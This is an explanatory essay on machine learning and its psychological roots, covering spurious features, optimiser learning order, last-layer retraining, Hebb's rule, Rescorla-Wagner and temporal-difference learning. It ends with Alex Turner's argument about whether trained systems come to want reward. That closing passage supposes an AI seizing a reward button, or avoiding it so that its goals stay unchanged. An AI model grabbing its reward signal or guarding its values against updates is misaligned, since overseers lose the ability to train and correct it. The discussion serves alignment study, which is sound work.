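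Researchers have more useful penalties than the one Q Home proposed, which treats all features alike. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which some features are spurious, meaning that they match the label in training but not in general. The error on the hardest kind of picture depends on how much the network uses both the spurious features and the real ones, so a good penalty has to make it rely less on spurious features and more on real ones.

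For the DeepDream plan, suppose the first network uses only wheels, as in Q Home's story, so its score is 2 × wheels − 1. Running it in reverse takes the wheels off the car and puts wheels on the poodle. Both pictures keep their labels, so the second set contains a poodle on wheels labeled "poodle". The only weights that fit all four pictures exactly give a score of 1 − 2 × curls. The network now classifies the poodle on wheels correctly, with a score of −1.

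But if the first network uses only curls, running it in reverse adds curls to the car and makes it (1, 1), the same numbers as a poodle on wheels. After the next round of training, the network calls the poodle on wheels a car. If the first network uses both features equally, a full alteration turns the car into (0, 1), which is an ordinary poodle with the label "car", and no weights can fit that contradiction. Smaller alterations avoid it but leave the poodle on wheels at 0.

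A third version goes from coarse to fine. One layer finds every circle, and the next gives each circle +1 if it is separate and −1 if it is connected. The score is the average. A poodle with 20 curls on four wheels scores (4 − 20) ÷ 24 = −0.67, so the network correctly calls it a poodle. A closely clipped poodle with two visible curls on four wheels scores (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33, so the network calls it a car. Image networks can take the highest value instead of the average. Ordinary cars and poodles would get the same scores as before, but the network would call any poodle with even one wheel a car.

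The result for the poodle on wheels therefore depends on which version an engineer picks and, for two of the versions, on details the post doesn't mention. The commenter was right that the idea was underspecified, but too quick to call it false. A training procedure is not true or false, and the DeepDream version does work in this small example if the first network uses wheels. Whether it would work in practice depends partly on how real networks learn, and both sides made claims about this that experimenters can check.

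### One feature at a time, or all at once

Q Home describes a network that learns one thing and then another, while the commenter describes one that learns everything in parallel. Both happen, depending on how engineers train the network.

Theorists can see this most clearly in a deep linear network with two layers. Call the strength of a feature's link to the right answers λ, and call the amount the network has learned of it θ. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the known equation for gradient descent with very small steps:

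rate of change of θ = θ × (λ − θ)

The first factor makes learning slow at the start, when θ is tiny. If two features have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.01, the stronger one is half learned at time 1.9 and the weaker one at time 4.6. At time 1.9, the weaker one has reached only 6% of its final value. Smaller starting values widen the gap.

Muon, a newer variant of gradient descent, evens out the sizes of the weight changes in different directions, so a strong feature no longer gets larger steps than a weak one. In a simplified form of Muon, θ grows at a rate of √θ until it reaches λ. The two features then grow at the same pace, and the weaker one finishes first because its λ is smaller.

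Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested the difference with a case much like a poodle on wheels. They took pictures of handwritten digits and added one bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. A network could learn the shape, the pixel or both. It relied on the shape alone for much longer when trained with ordinary gradient descent on small batches than with Muon. They then showed the networks digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit. By the end of training, the network trained with gradient descent followed the shape more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

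Learning one feature at a time is not always safer. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon did better on the shapes. A network that learns the strongest feature first will misclassify the poodle on wheels as a car if wheels are a stronger feature than curls.

They also tested whether networks find structure that different kinds of input share, which is closer to what Q Home wanted. A linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven different codes and had to produce a fixed pattern for each number through one of seven outputs. During training, each code appeared with only two of the outputs. After ordinary training, the network gave the right patterns for combinations of code and output it had never seen. After training with simplified Muon, it was right only on the training combinations. In this case, the network widened its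 concepts under ordinary training, without any special procedure.

Using equations for deep linear networks, Jacobs and Burkholz show that the noise from small batches can make Muon learn stronger features first again. In vision and language models, they found that smaller batches led to simpler internal representations, which fits the theory but is less direct evidence about the order of learning.

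*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes two-layer networks whose loss stays nearly flat for a long time, then drops suddenly as they learn a new feature. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that theorists have proved this pattern only in certain settings, and that proving it for the whole of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. In a large network, many such drops might also overlap and look smooth. The claim "smoothly-ish in parallel" was also stated in English, not mathematics, and it didn't specify the training rule, the batch size or the starting weights.

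More data can also lead a network to switch from a simple feature to a more complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as describing the data in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to state and 0.1 bits per picture to correct, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits to state and 0.01 per picture to correct. For 1,000 pictures the shortcut needs fewer bits (110 against 1,010), but for 20,000 the better rule does (1,200 against 2,010). On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from one kind of feature to another in the order this theory predicts.

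By the same arithmetic, more pictures would not help Q Home's network. If every car has wheels and no poodle does, the wheel shortcut makes no errors, so the better rule never becomes worth learning.

### Does a poodle on wheels destroy what the network knew?

Q Home also assumed that the new picture would make the old features useless. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) had published evidence against this five months earlier, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds were on water and landbirds were on land. A network trained on these pictures was right 98.1% of the time on average, but only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

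Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the whole network except its last layer, which turns the features into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of every combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. The network had already learned features that identify the birds, but its old last layer had given too much weight to the background.

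They also trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It scored only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but when the birds were shown against plain grey, it scored 94% on the kind it recognised less well. These networks had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied some of the features. But networks that started from random weights gave similar results on simpler pictures, which had an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, either of which was enough to give the answer. Even when the network completely ignored the bottom half, the experimenters could usually train a new last layer to read it. The exception was a task in which the digit always matched the image below it, and that image was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

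So a network that has learned about wheels doesn't have to learn from scratch to recognize a poodle on wheels. It may already have a feature for curls, and a few examples may be enough to change how much that feature counts. Someone still has to supply those examples, whereas Q Home wanted the network to work without them. The old features stay unchanged here only because the experimenters froze them.

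Later work has limited this result and partly explained it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but that the networks remained susceptible to spurious features. Others had noticed that retraining the last layer helped even when the new examples seemed as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, guessed that training squeezes the features of each class together around the majority, and that fresh examples undo this. This idea was also informal, but it was specific enough to test, and their measurements didn't support it. The squeezing either did not happen in normal training or happened too late. The gains came mainly from better balance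 in the new examples, and disappeared when the balance was the same as before.

### Training on pictures the network has altered

The commenter had pointed Q Home towards adversarial training, which is close to the DeepDream plan. A program uses the network's slopes to find a small change to a picture that raises the loss, then trains the network on the changed picture with its original label. It makes new changes as training goes on. The changes must stay small because, as in the example above, a car that has fully turned into a poodle should not keep the label "car".

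With an ordinary network, these changes usually look to a person like faint noise rather than wheels appearing under the poodle. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a reason not to read much into an ordinary network's slopes: researchers can alter them arbitrarily without affecting the network's accuracy. The slopes of an adversarially trained network agree better with human perception. If a program uses them to push a picture towards a class, the changes should look like recognisable features of that class, which is roughly what Q Home hoped to get from DeepDream.

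*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes how this kind of training suppresses a network's response to fine, high-frequency patterns, which can still be useful for prediction. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attempts to reconstruct recognisable people from a network. Features that people can't see generally remain predictive but don't necessarily help reconstruct them. Networks that better resisted small malicious changes generally had more recognisable structure in their slopes. An ordinary network may therefore tell cars from poodles by a feature that has no English name, rather than by wheels or curls.

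Adversarial training changes features in the direction Q Home wanted, but perhaps not very far. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main ways natural images vary with the main ways images can vary while a network still recognises them. The match was about chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones, which is far from the human-like abstractions Q Home had in mind.

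## Hebb's rule: connections strengthen between cells that fire together

Some ideas stated only in English become programs. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening the connections between certain cells, an idea usually remembered as "cells that fire together wire together". Within seven years, researchers were simulating his theory on an IBM computer. Hebb's own version was more careful than the slogan, but it left out two things that a network needs to work. Others discovered them only by working through the idea step by step.

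### The postulate and the cell assembly

A brain cell fires by sending an electrical pulse along a fibre called an axon, which meets other cells at junctions called synapses. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, assumed that if cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. He guessed that small knobs on A's axon grow where it touches B, but the rest of his theory depends only on the general assumption.

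Hebb called the general idea "an old one" and knew that critics had often rejected it. One of them was his doctoral supervisor, Karl Lashley, who doubted that synapses mattered for learning at all. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces Hebb's version to his 1932 master's thesis, where he wrote that an active cell comes to send more of its output to other active cells and less to inactive ones. In his 1949 statement, Hebb mentioned only the strengthening.

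Hebb's contribution was to use the idea to explain what the brain does between a sensation and a response. Even rats don't simply respond to whatever they sense at that moment. Animals expect things, pay attention and hesitate, and Hebb thought nobody had a serious account of how the brain produces this behavior.

Suppose a child looks at the same object many times, and it excites the same scattered cells each time. Existing connections between these cells strengthen until the cells form a web, which Hebb called a cell assembly. Activity can then keep circulating in the web after the object has gone. In a simple ring of cells, it would die out within about a hundredth of a second, because a cell must recover after firing. A web has alternative routes, so Hebb thought the activity could last half a second or more, roughly as long as a person attends to one thing.

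Hebb wanted the cell assembly to explain both memory and thought. The circulating activity would hold a new memory until the slower growth at the synapses made it permanent. The alternative routes would let the memory survive some brain damage. One assembly could set off another, and a series of them would be a train of thought.

Hebb presented all this in words and diagrams. He had looked at early attempts to describe groups of brain cells mathematically, and thought they had so far been forced to "simplify the psychological problem almost out of existence". He said this was not a criticism, and he expected such work to become valuable if someone found the right starting assumptions.

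### A network that can only be full on or full off

Peter Milner was an engineer who gave up nuclear research to study with Hebb after reading parts of the book in manuscript. In his memoir, *Peter M. Milner*, he recalls working on a safety system that shut down a Canadian reactor if its cooling water got too hot. In *The Cell Assembly* (1957), he used a reactor to explain why Hebb's network could not behave as Hebb had described.

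Activity in a network of brain cells stays level if each firing cell causes, on average, one other cell to fire, just as a nuclear reactor runs steadily if each atom that splits causes, on average, one more to split. In a reactor, a small rise in activity lowers that average, so the rise corrects itself. In Hebb's network, a small rise increases the average number of cells that each firing cell triggers, because a cell fires when enough pulses reach it at almost the same time, and this happens more often when more cells are active.

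Suppose the average is exactly 1 when 100 cells are firing, and changes in proportion to the number firing. If the number happens to rise to 110, the average becomes 1.1 and 121 cells fire in the next round. The following rounds have 146 and 214, and the number keeps growing until every cell is firing as fast as it can. If the number happens to fall to 90, the next rounds have 81, 66 and 43, and firing soon stops. Milner concluded that the network had only two stable levels, "full on" and "full off". A cell assembly needs a level in between, with some cells active and the rest quiet.

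Milner therefore added cells that inhibit their neighbours, making them less likely to fire. In his example, each firing cell could set off ten others without inhibition. As the activity spreads, more inhibitory cells fire, until only a tenth of the pulses set off another cell and each firing cell sets off one other on average (10 × 0.1 = 1). If activity rises further, fewer than a tenth of the pulses do so, and activity falls back. Milner also assumed that a firing cell inhibits its neighbours more than itself, so the activity stays within one group of cells until they tire and another group takes over.

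Hebb drew inhibitory connections in a 1934 student essay. But many physiologists rejected neural inhibition in the 1940s, and Brown reports that Hebb later admitted he "had been afraid to postulate" it.

Milner's repair was still a verbal argument with a few numbers. He could not say how far the extra pulses in a busy network would offset the extra inhibition, so he assumed that the quantities had suitable values. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, had already simulated networks on an IBM 704, using both Hebb's theory and Milner's ideas. Cell assemblies formed, grew and broke up in a network that began with no organisation, and the simulation showed a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But Rochester and colleagues reported that the assemblies "do not yet act just as the theory requires", and they planned to change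 both the theory and the program.

It is hard to tell whether Hebb's theory was at fault, because a program needs a number for everything the book left open, such as how quickly connections strengthen and how long cells stay fatigued, and any of those numbers could have been wrong. But the failure did show that the theory as published did not determine how an assembly would behave. *Tracing Recurrent Activity in Cognitive Elements (TRACE)*, a later mathematical model of a single assembly, treats Milner's inhibition as critical and adds two more controls, fatigue and a short-lived change in the strength of connections.

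### What the book started

Milner argued that, despite these gaps, many of Hebb's larger principles were valid whatever the individual cells turned out to do. He also thought that making the extra assumptions about cells in 1949 would have improved Hebb's theory, but that the improved theory "might never have been given a hearing".

Hebb's published theory attracted attention immediately. Researchers in his department studied how an animal's early surroundings affect its mental development, and what happens to people cut off from normal sights and sounds. According to Brown, Hebb discouraged students from designing experiments as narrow tests of the theory, because he thought this would limit them too much. Ten years after the book, he criticised the theory himself for being vague and had difficulty seeing how anyone could test the cell assembly by experiment. He still counted the research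 the theory had stimulated as part of the evidence for it, though this support is weak.

Stronger evidence came from electrodes that record single cells. Huyck and Passmore (2013), in *A Review of Cell Assemblies*, describe an experiment in which cells in monkeys' brains kept firing at a raised rate for up to a minute while the animals remembered where to find a reward. They cite many similar results and conclude that cell assemblies are "all but certain" to exist, though they are less sure that every concept has one.

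Huyck and Passmore also note that researchers have no agreed definition of a cell assembly. Some use the term for any group of cells that respond to the same thing, even if the group goes quiet as soon as the thing disappears, although Hebb proposed assemblies to explain activity that outlasts its cause. Huyck and Passmore call their own model informal and suggest that an assembly has between a thousand and ten million cells. So electrode recordings support Hebb's broad picture, but much of the detail that Rochester and colleagues had to supply is still unsettled.

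### Weights that grow without limit

The postulate about cells A and B is easier to write as an equation than the assembly. It has also attracted neuroscientists because it is local, meaning the change in a connection depends only on the two cells it joins. In gradient descent, by contrast, the slope for a weight in an early layer depends on the error at the output and on the weights in between. Nobody has strong evidence that the brain can deliver this information to each synapse.

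The simplest equation for Hebb's rule multiplies the activity of the two cells:

change in w = learning rate × output × input

The input is A's activity, the output is B's, and w is the strength of the connection between them. The formula leaves out Hebb's requirement that A help fire B, because the product of input and output shows only that both are active.

We can try the rule on the network with one weight, again with an input of 2, a learning rate of 0.05 and w starting at 1. The output is w times the input:

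step 1: w = 1 + 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 1.2

step 2: w = 1.2 + 0.05 × 2.4 × 2 = 1.44

step 3: w = 1.44 + 0.05 × 2.88 × 2 = 1.728

A larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger change in the weight. Each step increases w by 20%, so after 50 steps it is over 9,000. Gradient descent slowed down as w approached the right answer of 3, but Hebb's rule contains no right answer and, unlike reward-driven learning, no measure of success. The weakening that Hebb described in 1932 would not stop the growth, because it applies to inactive cells and both of these cells are active at every step.

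Someone who reads that A becomes better at firing B can easily imagine that the improvement levels off, as it does with practice. Hebb's sentence neither includes such a limit nor rules one out. In 1982 Erkki Oja, a Finnish computer scientist, published a version with a limit built in:

change in w = learning rate × output × (input − output × w)

The subtracted term is small when w is small and exceeds the input when w is large. In the network with one weight, w settles at 1, where the output equals the input and the bracket is zero. If w rises to 1.2, the bracket becomes 2 − 2.4 × 1.2 = −0.88, and the next two steps lower w to 1.09 and then 1.05. Oja's rule is still local, because it uses only the input, the output and the weight itself.

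The rule is more interesting for a unit with several inputs. Suppose a unit receives a person's arm length and leg length, in centimetres above or below average. Four people measure (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They differ most in overall size, since the people with the longest and shortest arms also have the longest and shortest legs.

The two weights start at 1 and 0, and we average each change over the four people. The outputs are then 2, −2, 1 and −1. Output times arm length averages 2.5, and output times leg length averages 1.5. With the plain rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.25 and 0.15 after one step. After ten steps they are nearly equal, at about 15.8 and 13.2, so the output mostly measures overall size, but they are still growing. With Oja's rule the weights also become equal, but they settle at about 0.71 each, where their squares add up to 1.

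Statisticians call this direction of greatest variation the first principal component. The unit has learned a useful feature, body size, from unlabelled examples. Hebb expected the brain to pick up structure from repeated experience, but it took algebra to identify which structure this rule picks up.

The algebra also suggests that the rule will fail when the way examples differ most has little to do with the task. In *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2026) tried an Oja-type rule on a network for classifying small photographs, and the rule performed poorly.

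### Hebbian changes without Hebb's rule

Neuroscientists have observed changes at synapses that fit Hebb's rule, and they often take these as indirect evidence that the brain doesn't learn by anything like gradient descent. Koplow and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe. Their argument depends on weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small share at each step. Leaving out the learning rate, each change then has two parts:

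change in w = learning signal − γ × w

The number γ sets the strength of the decay. In gradient descent, the learning signal is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed.

In the earlier network with one weight, an input of 2, and a right answer of 6, training ends at w = 2.67 instead of 3 if γ is 1. At that point, the learning signal pushes w up by 2.67 and the decay pulls it down by the same amount. Hebb's rule would also push w up, because the input and output are both positive. Without decay, training ends at 3, where the learning signal is zero, so there is nothing to compare with Hebb's rule.

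The argument for a whole layer takes only a few lines. Near the end of training the weights hardly change on average, so the two parts must cancel:

average learning signal = γ × w

We can compare this with Hebb's rule by multiplying each weight's learning signal by its average Hebbian change (output × input) and adding up the results for all the weights in the layer. A positive total means the two sets of changes point in broadly the same direction.

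total = γ × average of the sum of (w × input × output)

For each unit, the products w × input add up to its output, if we measure the output before the unit applies its fixed operation. The total is therefore:

total = γ × average of the sum of output²

Squares are never negative, so the total is positive unless every output is zero. The derivation doesn't use the loss or gradient descent, so any learning signal that balances weight decay must point, on average, in a broadly Hebbian direction. For gradient descent, Koplow and colleagues derive that the match also tends to hold for individual examples if the layer's inputs have about the same overall size each time.

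They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In one example from the end of training on the photographs, the similarity was 0.93 with weight decay and 0.05 without it.

Koplow and colleagues also tried a learning signal from a second network with random weights. This network responded to the input but had no information about the right answer, so its signal could not teach anything. In a small network, the similarity to Hebb's rule rose from 0 without decay to 0.50 with the strongest decay. In a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, it reached only 0.09. They chose the sign of each random change using a target size for the weights, which presumably helped growth and decay to balance. The experiment is therefore a good check on the algebra, but it doesn't show that random changes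 would look Hebbian if their signs weren't chosen this way.

Noise has the opposite effect. If random disturbances keep making the weights larger, the learning signal has to shrink them, which is the reverse of Hebb's rule. In a simple case, the effects of noise and decay cancel when the decay is proportional to the square of the noise, so doubling the noise means the decay must be four times as large to balance it. A small network followed this pattern closely. The networks that did best on new examples showed little similarity to Hebb's rule or its opposite, so a strong match to the rule doesn't indicate good learning.

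Koplow and colleagues tested only fairly small networks. In the larger of these, some layers went against Hebb's rule even with strong decay, probably because the weights had not reached a balance, and they have no theory of when this happens. They also doubt that the brain shrinks all its synapses at the same rate, though they extend the derivation to rates that differ from cell to cell.

They don't doubt that some brain cells follow Hebb's rule, but they argue that a neuroscientist who sees Hebbian changes cannot tell from the changes alone whether the rule produced them. Interfering with the cells could give better evidence. For example, an experimenter could make cell A repeatedly help to fire cell B when the animal has no error to correct. The connection should strengthen if Hebb was right about the cause, and stay the same if only errors drive learning. Hebb's sentence suggests this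 test because he wrote that A must take part in firing B. The slogan about firing together omits that condition, and a similarity of 0.93 doesn't measure whether it was met.

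## Surprise and reward: from animal conditioning to machines

Hebb's rule has no measure of success, so it strengthens a connection whether or not the result helps the animal. Psychologists who studied animals also proposed that animals repeat what turns out well and that they learn when something surprises them. Both ideas became equations, and programmers now train machines with later versions of them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner worked in the opposite direction, using an equation to argue that ordinary talk about reward gives people the wrong picture of what these machines learn.

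### The law of effect

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in wooden boxes with food visible outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, claw a string and push a bar. The cats scratched and bit at everything until some movement happened to work. They escaped faster with repeated trials, and in one case the time fell from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on the subject, quotes the "law of effect" that Thorndike drew from such experiments. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. More satisfaction or discomfort produces a bigger change. Thorndike did not quantify the law, and he later revised it, partly because reward and punishment turned out to work differently.

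The law was still clear enough for people to build machines from it. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves, and a person chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the person rewarded or punished the machine by adding beads to the boxes it had used or taking beads out.

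Michie's machine treats every move in a won game as good, including the blunders. Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961, meaning the problem of how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. The only hint in Thorndike's law is that satisfaction should follow an action "closely".

The language of reward also caused confusion. Sutton and Barto point out that Rosenblatt wrote about rewards and punishments, although his perceptrons learned from right answers. A program that learns by trial and error is told how good its action was, but not which action would have been best. Many researchers thought they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were not, and Sutton and Barto believe this is partly why real work on it became rare in the 1960s and 1970s.

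### Surprise as subtraction

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. Psychologists long assumed that an animal would connect any two events that occurred together often enough. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes an exception that Leon Kamin found in the late 1960s. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts an outcome, such as food, it learns little about a tone that the experimenter later plays with the light, however often food follows the two. Kamin called this blocking.

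The usual explanation was that the animal paid no attention to the tone, but this did not fit all of Kamin's results. He suggested that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. The animal already expects food when it sees the light, so the food is no surprise and the animal has no reason to learn about the tone.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation. Each cue has a strength, V, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present:

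change in V for each cue present = rate × (outcome − sum of V for all cues present)

The bracket measures the surprise. If food counts as 1 and the rate is 0.5, five trials pairing cue A alone with food raise A's strength from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97. When we then add cue B, the animal already predicts 0.97, so the surprise is only 0.03 and B gains 0.016. Without the earlier trials, B would have gained 0.5.

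This result depends on adding the strengths together. If the animal compared each cue with the outcome separately, B's strength would start at 0 and grow at full speed, and there would be no blocking. Kamin's verbal account doesn't specify how an animal combines its predictions.

The sum also means that a cue can lose strength even when food has followed it every time, which few people would guess from the proverb. If A and B are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then shown together with the usual food, the prediction is 2 and the outcome is 1. The surprise is −1, so both cues lose strength. Experimenters have since found such losses in animals.

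Rescorla and Wagner's equation is only one way to formalise surprise. Pearce and Hall (1980) write that it expresses "some aspects" of Kamin's ideas, and they distinguish theories in which the outcome loses its ability to produce learning from theories in which the cue does. Rescorla and Wagner's theory is in the first group, so it predicts that B gains almost nothing even on its first trial. If the cue loses this ability instead, the animal may first have to learn that B adds no information about the outcome, and B could gain something before that happens. The idea that animals learn only when surprised is compatible with both kinds of theory.

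Engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published essentially the same rule as Rescorla and Wagner's in 1960, as a way to train simple networks. The rule is gradient descent on the squared miss. For a network that adds up its weights for the cues present, the loss is (outcome − sum)², and the slope for each of those weights is −2 × (outcome − sum). Moving against the slope gives Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with their rate equal to twice the network's learning rate. This is why A closes a constant share of the remaining gap on each trial, as the network with one weight did.

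Psychologists then applied the rule to people. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment in which Gluck and Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. One symptom was equally good evidence for both, but people who saw it chose the rare disease more often. A network trained with the rule made the same mistake. In such a network, symptoms compete to predict a disease, much as A and B compete to predict food.

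Siegel and Allan don't present the model as correct. It ignores timing within a trial, and it treats the room where an experiment takes place as just another cue, which later evidence made doubtful. But psychologists kept using it because the alternatives were more complicated and, according to a review Siegel and Allan quote, had at least as many failures.

### Predicting the next prediction

In 1972 Harry Klopf proposed that individual brain cells seek pleasure. On his "hedonistic neuron" hypothesis, a cell treats signals that excite it as rewards and signals that inhibit it as punishments. When the cell fires, the synapses that helped to fire it become "eligible" for change. They strengthen if more reward soon arrives and weaken if more punishment does. This adds a third factor, reward, to Hebb's rule:

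change in w = learning rate × reward × trace of recent (input × output)

The trace fades with time, so a late reward has less effect.

Klopf's account was partly right about the brain. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which certain synapses showed lasting changes only if a pulse of a signalling chemical arrived within a window of up to 10 seconds after one cell helped fire another. But Klopf had assumed that rewards arrive through a cell's ordinary inputs, whereas in these experiments the signal came from elsewhere.

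Richard Sutton, now also known for his criticism of language models, and Andrew Barto took up Klopf's ideas in the late 1970s. The ideas convinced them that learning from consequences differs from learning from right answers, and that they should look for its principles in research on animals. Sutton then worked out learning rules based on changes between one prediction and the next. These became known as temporal-difference learning:

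error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner adjusts its current prediction by a fraction of the error. Rescorla and Wagner compared a prediction with the outcome of a whole trial, but this learner compares it with whatever reward has just arrived plus its next prediction, so it can learn before the outcome is known.

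Suppose a light comes on, then a tone replaces it, then food arrives. Set γ to 1 and move each prediction half of the way. The predictions after each trial are:

trial 1: light 0, tone 0.5

trial 2: light 0.25, tone 0.75

trial 3: light 0.5, tone 0.875

On the first trial the light gains no predictive value, because the tone doesn't yet predict food. From then on, the tone's prediction raises the light's. In a game, the same process can pass the effect of a win back to the early moves. A player no longer has to credit every move in a won game, because a move that leads to a worse position immediately produces a negative error.

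The temporal-difference rule also explains an effect that Rescorla and Wagner's equation can't. One of Pavlov's dogs had learned to expect food after hearing a metronome. An assistant then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Under the rule, the metronome's strength starts at 1 and the square's at 0, so the square's first error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and its strength rises to 0.5. But the metronome loses strength because no food comes, and by the third trial the square's strength is falling too, matching the rise and fall seen in animals.

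The best evidence for the rule as an account of animals is a prediction about blocking that nobody had tested. Take an animal that has fully learned cue A. Add cue B, but start B earlier and leave it on when A begins. Call their strengths a and b. The animal predicts b while B is on alone and a + b once A has joined it. With γ at 1, learning stops only when both errors are zero:

when A comes on: (a + b) − b = 0, so a = 0

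when food arrives: 1 − (a + b) = 0, so b = 1

B should therefore no longer be blocked, and should gain strength while A loses it. With γ at 0.9, B's strength ends at 0.9 and A's at 0.1. Sutton and Barto report that this result was unknown when they introduced the model. In 1987 Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed the prediction in rabbits by measuring the movement of their inner eyelids. Rescorla and Wagner's equation can't predict any effect of starting B earlier, because it doesn't represent when a stimulus starts within a trial.

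Temporal-difference learning soon became more useful to engineers than to psychologists. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined it with a neural network to learn backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions. A program could visit only a tiny fraction of them, so the network had to apply what it learned from those positions to similar ones. It played far better than earlier programs and, according to Sutton and Barto, eventually better than the best human players.

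Neuroscientists also noticed that dopamine-releasing cells behave much like the error in the equation. They fire more at an unexpected reward, and after training they respond to the earliest cue instead. If the expected reward doesn't come, they briefly stop firing. The idea "learn from surprise" is enough to predict some response to an unexpected reward, but the subtraction in the equation is needed to explain why the response moves to the cue.

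The equation alone can't predict how an animal responds over time. A theorist must also assume how the animal's brain represents a cue after it has been on for one second, or for two, and different assumptions predict very different response curves. So part of the model's success with animals depends on these assumptions.

Engineers did not strictly need animal research to arrive at temporal-difference learning. Arthur Samuel used a form of it in a checkers program in 1959, apparently inspired by Claude Shannon's suggestions for computer chess. Ian Witten published a version of the rule in 1977 that Sutton and Barto discovered only later. Klopf's idea of pleasure-seeking cells was further from the final rule than Samuel's program was, but it was valuable because it led Sutton and Barto to a large body of experiments that they could use to test and improve their equations.

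### Turner reads the equation back into words

Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learner's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward". Turner thinks most trained networks don't fit the common picture of a reinforcement learner as an animal that wants treats, and blames that picture partly on the word "reward".

The case rests on how policy-gradient methods work. In these methods, a network takes in a situation and gives a probability for each action. A program picks an action at random according to those probabilities, sees how much reward follows, and changes the weights. The simplest version, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is:

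change in weights = learning rate × reward × (slope of the action's probability ÷ that probability)

The slope gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. In a task with many steps, "reward" means the total reward from that action to the end. The division corrects for the program trying common actions more often. Without it, a common action could be favored just because it gets more updates, even if another action brought more reward.

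Suppose a cleaning robot with one weight, w, can put a piece of rubbish in the bin or leave it. The probability that it bins the rubbish is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 when w is 0. Each time it does, w increases by the learning rate times the reward times 1 minus this probability. If the learning rate and the reward are both 1, binning the first piece raises w from 0 to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. Binning the second adds 0.38 to w and raises the probability to 0.71. If the robot leaves the rubbish, the reward is 0 and w doesn't change.

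The robot becomes tidier, but it has no way to represent reward, let alone want it. The reward is a number in the training program, and the program never passes it to the network as an input. If the trainer stops giving rewards, the updates stop and the robot keeps binning rubbish as before.

Sutton and Barto's sentence can still be true of the training procedure, since on average the update moves the weights in the direction that most increases the expected reward. But training can optimise a quantity without producing a network that has that quantity as its goal. For example, gradient descent reduces the loss of a network that recognises dogs, but we don't conclude that the network wants a low loss.

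### From weights to wants

Turner then makes the stronger claim that advanced systems trained this way probably won't have reward as their main goal. To test for such a goal, he imagines offering a system a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. A "reward optimizer" reliably chooses the reward.

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as thoughts about friends or "the pizza shop is nearby". A person who was instead thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become more interested in reward itself. Turner therefore accepts that a system can come to care about reward, but expects this mainly if it is already thinking about reward when the reward arrives.

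He then asks the reader to replace "reward" with "cognition-updater". An AI might learn to put rubbish away because someone presses a button whenever it does, and later work out what the button does. If the button gives a treat, we expect the AI to seize the button. If the button changes how the AI will think in future, an AI that cares about tidy rooms has a reason to leave it alone, since pressing it could make the AI care about buttons.

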